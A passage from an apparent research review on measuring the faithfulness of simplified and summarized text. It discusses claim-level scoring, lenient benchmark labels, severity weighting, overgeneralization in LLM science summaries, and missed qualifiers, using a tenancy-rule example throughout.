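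In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how little a decisive error changes the average score. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions from six datasets, writing a paragraph for each. GPT-4o then made two altered copies of every answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that information falsified. In one falsified answer, Geronimo is a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache.

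For questions with a single correct answer, the average FActScore was 82.6% for the original answers and 76.6% for the falsified ones. For open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography, it fell from 83.6% to 78.8%. Getting the main point wrong lowered the score by only five or six points because answers contained 22 to 29 claims on average, so each claim was worth about four points. Removing the key information barely changed the score, which rose slightly to 82.8% for single-answer questions.

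The dilution also increases with length. Wanner and colleagues recalculated the score after each claim in an answer. In the falsified answers, the score began at around 60%, because the wrong information usually came early, and then rose as correct background accumulated. A model can therefore improve its score by adding safe facts around a mistake. Explanations and definitions, which a simplifier has good reason to add, have the same effect.

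### Whether human labels follow the strict rule

Researchers usually validate faithfulness metrics against human labels, and most benchmarks give each summary a single label, faithful or unfaithful. By the usual definition, an annotator should label a summary unfaithful if any sentence lacks support. *Averaging Bias*, published in August 2026, tests whether annotators follow this definition or pass summaries that are mostly right.

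The researchers used five openly available models as judges: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each judge marked every sentence of every summary in four benchmarks as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). They then took the minimum and the mean of each summary's marks, and calculated how strongly each of these two scores correlated with the benchmark's label.

If annotators followed the strict rule and the judge never made a mistake, the minimum would equal the label every time, for a correlation of 1. The mean would always do worse, because it gives different values to a summary with one bad sentence and a summary with three, while the label is the same. Suppose a summary has M sentences and each is faithful with probability p, independently of the others. The correlation r between the mean and a strict label is then given by

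> r² = M × p^(M−1) ÷ (1 + p + p² + … + p^(M−1))

With three sentences and p = 0.8, r is about 0.89. So if the mean matches the labels as well as the minimum does, the annotators probably weren't applying the strict rule.

Real judges make mistakes, and their mistakes affect the minimum more than the mean. In a four-sentence summary with no errors, one false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only to 0.75. The researchers therefore calculated how often a judge could be wrong before the test stopped working. To estimate the judges' actual error rates, they labelled the sentences of 25 summaries per benchmark themselves.

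The table gives the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, followed by the number of judges for which the mean correlated better than the minimum. The last two columns come from a manual review of *suspicious* summaries, which were labeled "faithful" although all five judges had flagged at least one sentence.

| Benchmark | Minimum | Mean | Judges favouring the mean | Suspicious share of "faithful" summaries | Flagged sentences confirmed unfaithful |
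|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

On these figures, the labels track the mean at least as well as the minimum. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the two benchmarks with the clearest results are the least suitable for the test. HaluEval treats existing reference summaries of news articles as faithful and pairs them with unfaithful ones written by ChatGPT. Because its labels don't come from annotators, the gap between 0.39 and 0.47 doesn't show how people judge summaries. Some of the errors the review confirmed in HaluEval are leftovers from web pages, such as navigation text at the end of a reference summary.

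AggreFact-Other includes answers and claims from many kinds of source, and the program that split them into sentences often produced fragments. The researchers set aside 54% of the sentences they sampled from it as unclear. For two of the judges, the highest sentence score correlated with the label better than the mean did. A sensible annotator would not pass a text because its best sentence is right, so something other than averaging must explain part of that result.

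The other two benchmarks have the opposite problem, because the gap between mean and minimum is very small. A simulation in the paper shows that a small gap can still hide a strong bias. On AggreFact-CNN, the mean would lead the minimum by only 0.03 even if annotators had averaged on 60% of the summaries. The small gap doesn't prove such a bias, though. The judges' error rates on AggreFact-CNN, 12% to 16%, are also close to the 17.5% that the test can tolerate, and the confidence intervals for all five judges extend past it.

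The manual review is more convincing. Across the four benchmarks, it confirmed that 61 of 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful, even though they came from summaries labeled "faithful". However, the researchers did the reviewing themselves, and the samples were small. The frequency of such errors also varies widely. On AggreFact-CNN, only 15 summaries counted as suspicious, which is probably an undercount because all five judges had to agree and they missed subtle errors on that benchmark.

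AggreFact-CNN may have fewer hidden errors because, in several of its component datasets, annotators marked individual words or sentences, and the benchmark then counted any summary with a marked error as inconsistent. Annotators who check a summary piece by piece have less opportunity to approve the whole summary based on a general impression.

The researchers repeated the test inside single sentences, using two datasets whose annotators had labelled each sentence directly. They split the sentences into about five claims each, and the mean beat the minimum in all ten combinations of judge and dataset. For Qwen3-32B on TofuEval's dialogue summaries, the correlation was 0.47 using the mean and 0.34 using the minimum. They also reviewed 20 suspicious sentences by hand and found a real error in nine. Several of these errors were failures of reasoning. One sentence says that a city will provide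 a 10.4-acre parcel for housing, but the source reports only a recommendation to approve the terms. Another presents certain concentrations as generally applicable, but in the source they apply only to two laboratory systems.

The sentence about concentrations comes from MSumBench, a dataset introduced in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025). Under its annotation rules, a sentence remains consistent even if it omits details or uses broader terms, so an annotator who passed the sentence about concentrations may have been following the rules rather than averaging. These rules make sense for summaries, which have to be shorter than their sources, but applied to a simplified law, they could excuse a missing exception.

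### How lenient labels affect the ranking of metrics

Lenient labels affect which metrics researchers choose, because researchers rank metrics by how well they agree with the labels. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 summaries, 60 are faithful throughout, 25 have one bad sentence, and 15 are mostly wrong. The annotators label the clear cases correctly but pass 15 of the 25 summaries with one bad sentence. A perfect strict checker fails all 25, so it disagrees with 15 labels and scores 85%. A careless checker that handles the clear cases correctly but passes all 25 disagrees with only 10 labels and scores 90%. Researchers using this benchmark would choose the careless checker, although it misses every isolated error.

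The models that write the text can learn the same preference because, as *Averaging Bias* points out, developers also use human labels for training. When labelers approve mostly correct answers, training does little to remove the last mistake.

Lenient labels do not always favour averaging metrics. FIZZ, which takes the lowest score, beat SummaC and AlignScore on news summaries, as described above. But a benchmark can only rank metrics by the standard its labels use. It is safer to have annotators label each sentence or claim, and then have a program apply the researchers' chosen rule to those labels.

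### Trivial and fatal errors

The strict rule, however, scores a trivial error the same as a serious one. Suppose someone corrects the last sentence of the leaflet so that it states the exception, but changes the fifth to "The notice is a typed letter." The tenancy rule requires only that the notice be in writing, so the new claim is unsupported, but it is harmless because a tenant who sends a typed letter has met the requirement. The mean is still 0.9 and the minimum is still 0, so neither score distinguishes this leaflet from the one that could cost a tenant months of rent.

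The minimum also magnifies the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, a perfect ten-claim text has a 40% chance of failing. With 30 claims, the chance is 79%. The mean would be about 0.95 in both cases. For a long text, a strict result from an imperfect checker may reflect the text's length more than its accuracy, and an annotator who passes a long summary with one small slip may be judging reasonably.

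One compromise is the *geometric mean*, the nth root of the product of n scores, which is more sensitive to low scores than an ordinary mean. If nine claims score 1 and one scores 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.91 and the geometric mean is 0.79. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) combines claim scores this way, but gives the whole response the worst possible score if the evidence against any claim outweighs the evidence for it.

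This method would probably separate the two leaflets, because the rule contradicts the claim that fault makes no difference but only fails to support the claim about the typed letter. But a contradicted claim is not always more harmful than an unsupported one. A leaflet that said 31 days instead of 30 would contradict the rule and receive the worst score, although a tenant who waited one extra day would lose nothing. Output A might do fairly well because none of its claims contradict the rule, even though it omits the written notice and the exception.

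A score can separate trivial errors from fatal ones only if it accounts for how important each claim is. Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, whether or not the claim was correct. When they falsified the key information in single-answer responses, precision on the vital claims alone fell from 72.8% to 48.7%, four times the drop in FActScore. The drop was much smaller for open-ended answers, from 82.7% to 75.4%, because they contained an average of about 11 vital claims and one error was again only a small part of the total.

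Wanner and colleagues also applied the strict rule to the vital claims only, so that an answer fails if any vital claim is wrong. This flagged 90% of the falsified single-answer responses and 74% of the falsified open-ended ones, but also 45% and 53% of the original answers, respectively. Some of those originals probably contained real errors, since GPT-4o wrote them without any check, but a metric that fails about half of ordinary answers is hard to use as a filter. Like other precision measures, the rule also missed omissions, and it flagged a slightly smaller share of the answers that lacked the key information than of the originals.

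Deciding how much weight to give each claim is harder, and Wanner and colleagues leave the question open. Jafari and colleagues weight claims when they measure recall but count them equally when they measure precision. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives more weight to claims that appear in more of the answers. This could hide errors in simplified text. If models tend to drop the exception when they explain a rule, few of the answers will include it, so it will receive a low weight and the metric will barely penalize a model that drops it.

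Another approach is to weight the errors instead of the claims, as Le does with a weighted accuracy rubric for simplified Vietnamese law. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial questions, deducts 3 points for a minor error, 12 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, which includes any error that reverses the core conclusion. It deducts only once for claims that share an underlying mistake, and it caps the score at 60 if there is a critical error. If a text would otherwise score 100, the typed letter would lower it to 97. The false claim about fault would lower it to 75, which looks like a pass, but the cap reduces the dangerous leaflet's score to 60. The cap is like a milder version of the strict rule, applied only to serious errors.

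Models with the same error rate can differ in how serious their errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 openly available models on 10,000 questions and rated the severity of each error from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6% of the time. In the upper part of the scale, however, errors became about 13 times rarer with each additional point of severity for Ministral but only about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's errors were more often serious. The exact factors are uncertain, and the ranking of the models changed considerably when the scale had fewer levels.

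Weighting errors by severity brings back disagreement that a simple count avoids. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two models from different families used identical instructions to grade 613 facts from clinical notes as critical, supporting or peripheral, and disagreed on 93. The instructions can also contain a poor judgment that every grader then repeats. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which checks AI-written research papers, classifies incorrect numbers as major errors and overly strong generalizations as minor ones. If a judge applied that scheme to the tenancy rule, a wrong article number would be a major error, while the missing exception in Output A would be a minor one at most.

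## Distorted conditions and widened scope

The missing exception in Output A is an example of a broader failure, in which a simplified text keeps its source's main claim but drops or changes a limit on it. The limit may be a condition or exception, the population the claim covers, a quantity such as a dose or deadline, or the degree of certainty. Omitting a limit changes the claim that remains, unlike omitting a whole fact, which makes the text less complete.

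*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. According to the trial's abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and turned the result of one trial into a general claim about the drug.

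### Why a shorter rule can be a stronger rule

Cutting a descriptive word from a plain assertion is usually harmless because the shorter sentence claims less and still follows from the original. For example, if there is a red car outside, there is a car outside. In other positions, the same cut makes the sentence claim more than the original supports.

| Source | After the cut | Does the source entail it? |
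|---|---|---|
| There is a red car outside. | There is a car outside. | Yes |
| If you drive a red car, you park free. | If you drive a car, you park free. | No |
| Every red car needs a permit. | Every car needs a permit. | No |
| No red cars may enter. | No cars may enter. | No |
| The car may be stolen. | The car is stolen. | No |

The second rule gives free parking to drivers of blue cars, which the first rule does not cover. In the last row, unlike the others, "may" weakens the whole claim rather than narrowing down which car is meant, so cutting it makes even a plain assertion stronger.

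Linguists call a position *upward-entailing* if replacing a narrower term there with a broader one keeps a true sentence true, and *downward-entailing* if only the reverse replacement does. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example that "Mary didn't write a paper" entails "Mary didn't write a linguistics paper", but not vice versa. Downward-entailing positions are common. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026), citing a 2009 analysis by MacCartney, lists negation, quantifiers, "if" clauses and superlatives as sources of them, and notes that linguists still disagree about how to classify "only".

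The requirements of the tenancy rule stand in an "if" clause, and "unless" works like "if not". Let D mean that a serious defect remains unrepaired after 30 days, N that the tenant gave written notice, C that the tenant caused the defect, and E that the tenant may end the lease early. Then:

> The rule: if D and N and not C, then E.
>
> Output A: if D, then E.

Output A's single requirement covers everyone who meets the rule's three, along with many people who don't. Suppose 100 tenants have waited more than 30 days for the repair of a serious defect. Seventy of them wrote to the landlord, and ten of those seventy caused the defect themselves. The rule lets 60 tenants leave. Under Output A, all 100 can leave, which is wrong for the 30 who only telephoned and the ten who caused the damage. Cutting the notice requirement also removes the date from which the 30 days run.

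A simplifier can also make an "if" clause too narrow, and the entailment test does not catch this error. Suppose it changes "written notice" to "a typed letter" and keeps the rest of the rule. A typed letter is a written notice, so the original rule entails the new version. (In the ten-claim leaflet, "The notice is a typed letter" was unsupported because it was a plain assertion, not part of an "if" clause.) Yet a tenant who sent a handwritten letter would probably conclude that she doesn't qualify. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that people usually take more from an "if" sentence than its strict logic contains. A common account is that they assume the speaker has mentioned everything relevant, so the stated condition looks like the only one.

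A sound check of a simplified rule has to confirm that the output keeps every requirement in the source and adds none.

### How entailment models handled the reversal

*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) introduced MED, a large set of sentence pairs for testing entailment classifiers on this reversal, under the name *monotonicity reasoning*. The best classifiers of the time all did substantially worse on it than on earlier tests. Classifiers that were better at upward inferences were worse at downward ones. When training examples were added, accuracy in each direction depended on how many examples of that direction the training set contained. The classifiers had apparently learned to prefer one direction rather than to tell the two apart.

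In *HELP* (2019), Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues found that extra training helped more with inferences that replace one word with another than with downward inferences that involve "or" or an added modifier. Cutting "written" from "written notice" belongs to the second group. *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning* (2021) reports good results on both upward and downward inferences from a model that follows the sentence's grammatical structure, so the problem was not beyond the methods of the time.

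These results help explain why a classifier like those in SummaC, which dates from the same period, might give Output A a high score, but they don't show how a current LLM judge would do. Some indirect evidence suggests that language models represent the distinction. *Finding Structure in Language Models* studied words such as "any" and "ever", which sound natural only in downward-entailing positions. For example, "if you notice any defects" is fine, but "I noticed any defects" is not. The models it tested used a general notion of monotonicity to predict where such words can appear. But placing "any" correctly is much easier than noticing that one of two long rules has lost a requirement.

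### Broader claims in summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often language models broaden scientific findings. They collected 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical and half from multidisciplinary or psychological journals, along with 100 full medical articles. Ten models wrote 4,900 summaries of these texts, 4,300 of them from abstracts. Two specialists then coded each text for three markers of a broad conclusion:

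- A *generic statement* makes a claim about a whole category without a quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense claim presents a result as generally true, whereas a past-tense claim ties it to the people studied.
- A recommendation tells readers or officials what to do, whereas a description only reports a finding.

A text counted as "generalized" if its conclusions contained at least one marker. A third researcher independently coded 100 of the texts without knowing which were AI-written, and agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

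The main measure subtracts the number of source texts with a generalized conclusion from the number of summaries with one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries, so the overgeneralization rate was 45%. The table gives the rates for several models under three prompts. The first asked for a summary, the second added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and the third told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

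| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |
| Claude 2 | −1% | not tested | not tested |

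The study's headline range of 26% to 73% comes from LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Claude 2's figure is negative because its summaries contained one fewer generalized conclusion than the abstracts. The most common change across models was from a quantified claim to a generic one.

Most models generalized conclusions more often when asked for accuracy. Across the study, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.9 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the simple one, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and generalized less often with the accuracy prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they did not test this explanation. Their prompt also didn't mention scope, and an instruction to keep every dose, time limit and population might work better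 than a general warning about inaccuracies.

The *temperature* setting, which controls how random a model's word choices are, had a larger effect. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot in a browser can't change this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. The paper describes this as nearly five times as likely, which treats odds as probabilities. If 40% of the expert summaries had generalized, for example, the same odds ratio would mean that about 76% of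 the AI summaries did, which is not quite double. The comparison included no Claude model, and four of the six sets of AI summaries came from versions of GPT-4 Turbo.

The Claude models had the lowest rates, between −1% and 20%, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend them for summarizing science. They report that no Claude model differed significantly from the original abstracts, whereas ChatGPT-4.5 did. But with the simple prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 performed practically the same, with generalized conclusions in 40 and 41 summaries. Their p-values, 0.064 and 0.047, fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, but neither met the study's corrected threshold of 0.025. The evidence for a difference is much stronger for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

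### Whether broader wording is an error

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the three markers are features of language and do not show that a claim is wrong. Abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most cautious texts scientists write, so almost any rewording will look broad by comparison. In the discussion sections of the same papers, authors routinely generalize further than the AI summaries did. Readers also expect a summary to include some interpretation. On this view, the study shows that models depart from the wording of abstracts, but not whether they exaggerate or make reasonable inferences.

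Peters and Chin-Yee anticipate much of this. They accept that broad claims are sometimes warranted and that members of the public want to know what a result means for them now. They used the original text as the standard and did not judge whether any generalization was justified. They reply that researchers may have avoided a broader claim because the evidence did not support it, and that someone who asks only for a summary should get the scope of the original.

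The reply is persuasive for plain-language versions of medical findings, because their readers can't check the scope themselves. But the study's examples show that the markers group together changes of very different importance. In one original, bariatric surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers, and DeepSeek's summary changed "was" to "is". The study counts both this change and LLaMA's claim that dulaglutide is safe and effective as broadening, though hardly any patient would act differently because of the change from "was" to "is".

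The markers also miss some losses. A summary stating that dulaglutide "was better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes" would omit the dose and the 26-week period but still count as restricted, because it uses the past tense, describes a particular group and makes no recommendation. The rates in the table therefore do not measure how many summaries lost an important limit.

Comparing a summary with its source can't reveal overconfidence that was already in the source, because a faithful summary would repeat it. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) analysed 44,946 papers from four machine-learning and language-technology conferences and found 23% less hedging in papers submitted after ChatGPT's release than in earlier ones. They attribute the decline to AI-assisted writing, though a comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes.

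The models in the 2025 study are now old. When Grawitch gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the paper itself with the study's three prompts, they did not reliably produce the same generalizations. Grawitch describes this as an anecdote, and one paper is too little evidence to estimate how often these models overgeneralize.

### How readers and models interpret generic statements

Generic statements are hard to check because they allow exceptions. "Birds fly" remains true although penguins don't. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as default rules, which hold unless something more specific overrides them. A checker can find support in the trial for "dulaglutide improves blood sugar control", and the patients who did not benefit do not refute it. Whether the sentence exaggerates the finding depends on how readers understand it.

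Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested this with 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. Everyone rated 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine on five-point scales, including how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. Each conclusion had a generic version ("statins reduce the risk"), a past-tense version and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions in 50 runs each.

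Overall, participants judged the generic forms to apply more widely than the past-tense forms (by 0.36 points) and the hedged forms (by 0.30 points). The groups also rated the generics differently, and the table shows each group's difference from laypeople in points.

| Group | How widely generics apply | How credible generics are |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
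| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

If researchers write "statins reduce the risk" and mean it narrowly, lay readers will take it more broadly. A simplified text can therefore widen the claim for its new audience even if it copies the sentence word for word, and no comparison with the source would reveal the change.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggested that developers add a hidden instruction to users' prompts so that chatbots report results in the past tense. In the newer study, however, laypeople judged past-tense conclusions to apply considerably more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so they may not understand from the tense alone that a result concerns only the people studied. Naming those people in the sentence would be more explicit.

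The participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant, medium-sized result from one study. Of those who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests that" and 6% preferred the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its runs, often with the explanation that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek chose it in only 4%, so not all models choose generics often.

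Ratings from a chatbot don't show why it broadens claims when it summarizes. Fifty answers from one model also aren't equivalent to answers from fifty people, and some of the models' high ratings may reflect other published evidence for the same findings. The ratings are more worrying for LLM judges, because a judge that rates generic claims as widely applicable and highly credible may be less likely to mark one as an overstatement.

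### Scoring each qualifier

Splitting a sentence into atomic facts can separate a claim from the qualifiers that limit it. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) call some facts "too atomic" because, out of context, they can look supported by evidence that concerns something else. Restoring the context makes a claim longer, which makes it harder to tell which part is wrong.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, try to solve both problems. A language model breaks the text into *base claims*, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches any limits to them as separate *qualifiers*. One of their examples is the statement that France had a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. The base claim is that France has a population of 64.5 million. One qualifier gives the year, and the other gives the exclusion. The model then checks the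 claim against the evidence and lists the parts that fail. Every base claim and every qualifier counts as one unit:

> TriQuaScore = supported units ÷ all units

If the example also states that France is in Europe, it has four units and scores 3/4 with the wrong year. VeriScore does not split the population claim, so it would reject the whole claim and give a score of 1/2.

Suppose now that a simplifier reproduces the tenancy rule but writes "10 days" instead of "30 days". TriQua allows a qualifier to modify only the base claim and not another qualifier, so the deadline would probably stay in the same unit as the repair:

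The base claim is that a tenant can end the lease early. The condition is that the landlord has not repaired a serious defect within 10 days of written notice, and the exception is when the tenant caused the defect.

The condition fails and the other two units pass, for a score of 2/3 (0.67). The output shows an editor exactly which part is wrong, but the score is less useful. A tenant who followed this version could leave on day 11 and break the lease, yet the text gets credit for the claim that tenants can leave early. If the simplifier had written "60 days", the score would probably also be 0.67, although a tenant who waited 60 days would lose only time.

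A missing qualifier may not lower the score. Output A has a base claim and one condition, that the landlord does not fix a serious defect within 30 days. In the checking step, the model is instructed to compare each component of the claim with the evidence. It is not instructed to check whether the evidence contains further conditions, and it may fill in minor gaps and focus on the core assertion. Both components match the rule, so Output A could score 2/2, or 1.0.

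A strict model might still answer that the rule does not fully support the claim. It would then have to name the component that failed, but the missing component is not among Output A's units. If it named the condition, the score would be 0.5. If it named "written notice" instead, the program would find no match among those units and, under the matching procedure that Liu and colleagues describe, would mark nothing as unsupported.

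Liu and colleagues have a test that would probably catch Output A, but they use it to check the quality of their splitting step. A judge decides whether each extracted fact follows from the text it came from. The judge must fail any fact that has lost an "if", an "unless" or a word such as "might", and one example in the instructions is a refund that depends on cancelling within a week. The judge may accept the loss of a date from a plain statement such as "Alice played for Team B in 2008". These rules match the logic of the car examples fairly well. But the test compares the extracted facts with the simplified text, not the simplified text with its source. If Output A has already lost the written notice, a perfect extraction of Output A will lack it too.

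The same instructions could be used to compare a simplified rule with the original. Alternatively, a program could also extract qualifiers from the source and count how many remain in the output. That would measure recall, and someone would have to decide which qualifiers matter. Liu and colleagues measure only precision because they consider such decisions subjective.

TriQuaScore's tests give little evidence of how well it handles rules. One test used 157 ChatGPT-written biographies with human labels, and biographies contain many dates and places but few exceptions. When both methods used the largest Qwen3.5 model, TriQuaScore's average distance from the human scores was 0.082, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore. On short claims that came with their evidence, the same model did slightly better when it judged the whole claim (an F1 of 86.2%) than when it split the claim (85.9%), and the gap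 was wider with a smaller Qwen model.

### Definitions with a phrase missing

A judge that reads the whole text still has to notice that something is missing. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested this on definitions from an international standard vocabulary. A program made false versions of 4,618 definitions. In 2,678 it removed one phrase and left a grammatical sentence, and in the other 1,940 it swapped key words for related but wrong ones. Five models, one of them tested with and without a reasoning mode, then judged whether each true or false definition was correct.

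| Model | Accepted correct definitions | Rejected those with a phrase removed | Rejected those with words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 91.6% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 87.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 89.6% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3% | 94.4% | 98.7% |

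Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about half of the definitions that lacked a phrase. The other models accepted far fewer, but only because they rejected nearly everything, including most of the correct definitions. Averaging the first two columns gives every model a rough balanced accuracy of 55% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. So Opus was more lenient, but none of the models could reliably tell a complete definition from an incomplete one.

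Missing phrases were harder to detect than wrong words for every model. All six setups accepted the same 69 false definitions, and 62 of those had a phrase removed. One says that in a "conversational" system "the interaction resembles a human dialog", but omits that the interaction is between the user and the system.

In some cases, a model accepted a definition with a phrase missing but supplied the missing information in its explanation. The standard defines *standby redundancy* as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". The false version ended at "occurs". GPT-5.2 with reasoning called it correct, but explained that the spare elements start when the primary element fails. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a definition of *demand paging*, a way of managing computer memory, that omitted "to main storage", but its explanation described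 pages moving into main memory. Ejaz and colleagues conclude that broad background knowledge can hide an omission, because the model completes the definition and then judges the completed version.

At other times Opus identified the gap but treated it as unimportant. Ejaz and colleagues read 50 of its explanations for accepting false definitions, and in 62% of them Opus reasoned soundly or at least recognized the problem. This leniency is sometimes reasonable, because a program chose the phrases to remove and some of the shortened definitions would satisfy a human expert.

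The models in this study worked from memory, whereas a judge of simplified text usually has the source in front of it. Having the source makes the comparison easier, but it could also lead the judge to fill in a phrase that the output omits. A judge that has just read the tenancy rule may read the requirement for written notice into Output A. Asking the judge to list the rule's requirements first, and then to quote the words in the output that express each one, would make this gap-filling harder.

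## Wrong inferences and misread terms

A *wrong inference* is a conclusion that a text presents as following from its source when it does not. A simplified text can contain one even when it keeps every condition in its source, as Output B did when it restated the tenancy rule and then added "So landlords must repair every defect within 30 days."

A wrong inference is harder to find than an invented fact. If Output B had included a "Form 12" for tenants to fill in, an editor could search the rule for a form, find none and delete the sentence. But the landlord, the defect, the repair and the 30 days are all in the rule, and the error is in how Output B combines them.

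An editor can expose such an error by finding a *counterexample*, a case where the source is true and the conclusion is false. Suppose a country has the tenancy rule but no other law on repairs, and a landlord leaves a cracked tile for a year. The rule still holds, but the landlord has broken no duty.

The same method works on conclusions that are only likely. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) studies *defeasible inference*, in which new information can weaken a conclusion. If some people are sitting around a rectangular table, they may well be having a work meeting, but learning that they are toddlers makes this much less likely. Since the original description could fit toddlers, it does not entail a meeting.

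Splitting a conclusion into parts does not make it easier to check. Srikanth and Rudinger had six models, all from 2024 or earlier, judge 1,000 short inferences, first whole and then in pieces. The two sets of judgments conflicted in 12% of cases for GPT-4o and 26% for GPT-3.5. All six models were right less often when their verdicts on the pieces were combined than when they judged the whole inference at once.

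### False causes, reversed outcomes and misread terms

A single word can imply a *false cause*, as the order of sentences did in the heating story. For example, the bariatric surgery abstract that Peters and Chin-Yee studied reports only an association between the surgery and fewer cancers. A simplified version saying that the surgery *prevents* cancer would add a causal claim, even though the patients who had surgery may have differed from the others in ways that also affect cancer risk.

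A *reversed outcome* is the opposite of what happened or what someone decided. In an example from *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024), Jane, who doesn't want a stressful journey, writes "let's meet at 4:30 instead of 5", and a model's summary reports that she suggested meeting later.

A summary can easily reverse the meaning of a court ruling because rulings often describe the decision they overturn. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark for legal tasks, uses a Supreme Court case about a mortgage contract. The court held that the contract was void because the plaintiff lacked the mental capacity to make it. It rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. A false summary written for the benchmark says that the Supreme Court upheld the lower court, reduced capacity to a fixed IQ threshold and treated the plaintiff's court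 filing as invalid. The lower court, the low IQ and the filing all appear in the ruling, but the summary misstates the court's view of each.

The benchmark contains 1,414 statements that a model must accept or reject. One annotator drafted them, and three lawyers checked them. The model that accepted the reversed summary, A.X-3.1-Light, accepted every statement in the benchmark, so we can learn little about this summary in particular from its answer. The table gives the average results of 13 models on summaries of rulings, by the type of error in the false summaries. The last column gives the score for always choosing the more common answer.

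| Type of error | Correct answers | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, including the reversed ruling | 86.3% | 58.2% |
| Passing judgment in the court's place | 77.4% | 60.0% |
| Omission | 60.0% | 58.2% |
| Misapplied statute | 59.4% | 52.0% |

Models given the ruling can usually spot a false account of it, but they do little better than the simple strategy when a summary applies the wrong legal provision. However, each row is based on only 10 or 11 source items. The models also judged summaries that someone else had written, so the results do not show how often a model reverses a ruling when it writes the summary itself.

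A model's answer can also depend on how the request is worded. For some items, *TriBench-Ko* includes the same question twice, once in neutral wording and once in a reworded or leading form, such as one that first asks whether the lower court's ruling isn't more persuasive. GPT-4o gave the right answer 74% of the time but was right under both wordings for only 64% of the statements. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 87% and 84%. People who ask for a simplified text often reveal the answer they want, as a tenant might by asking "So I can move out, right?"

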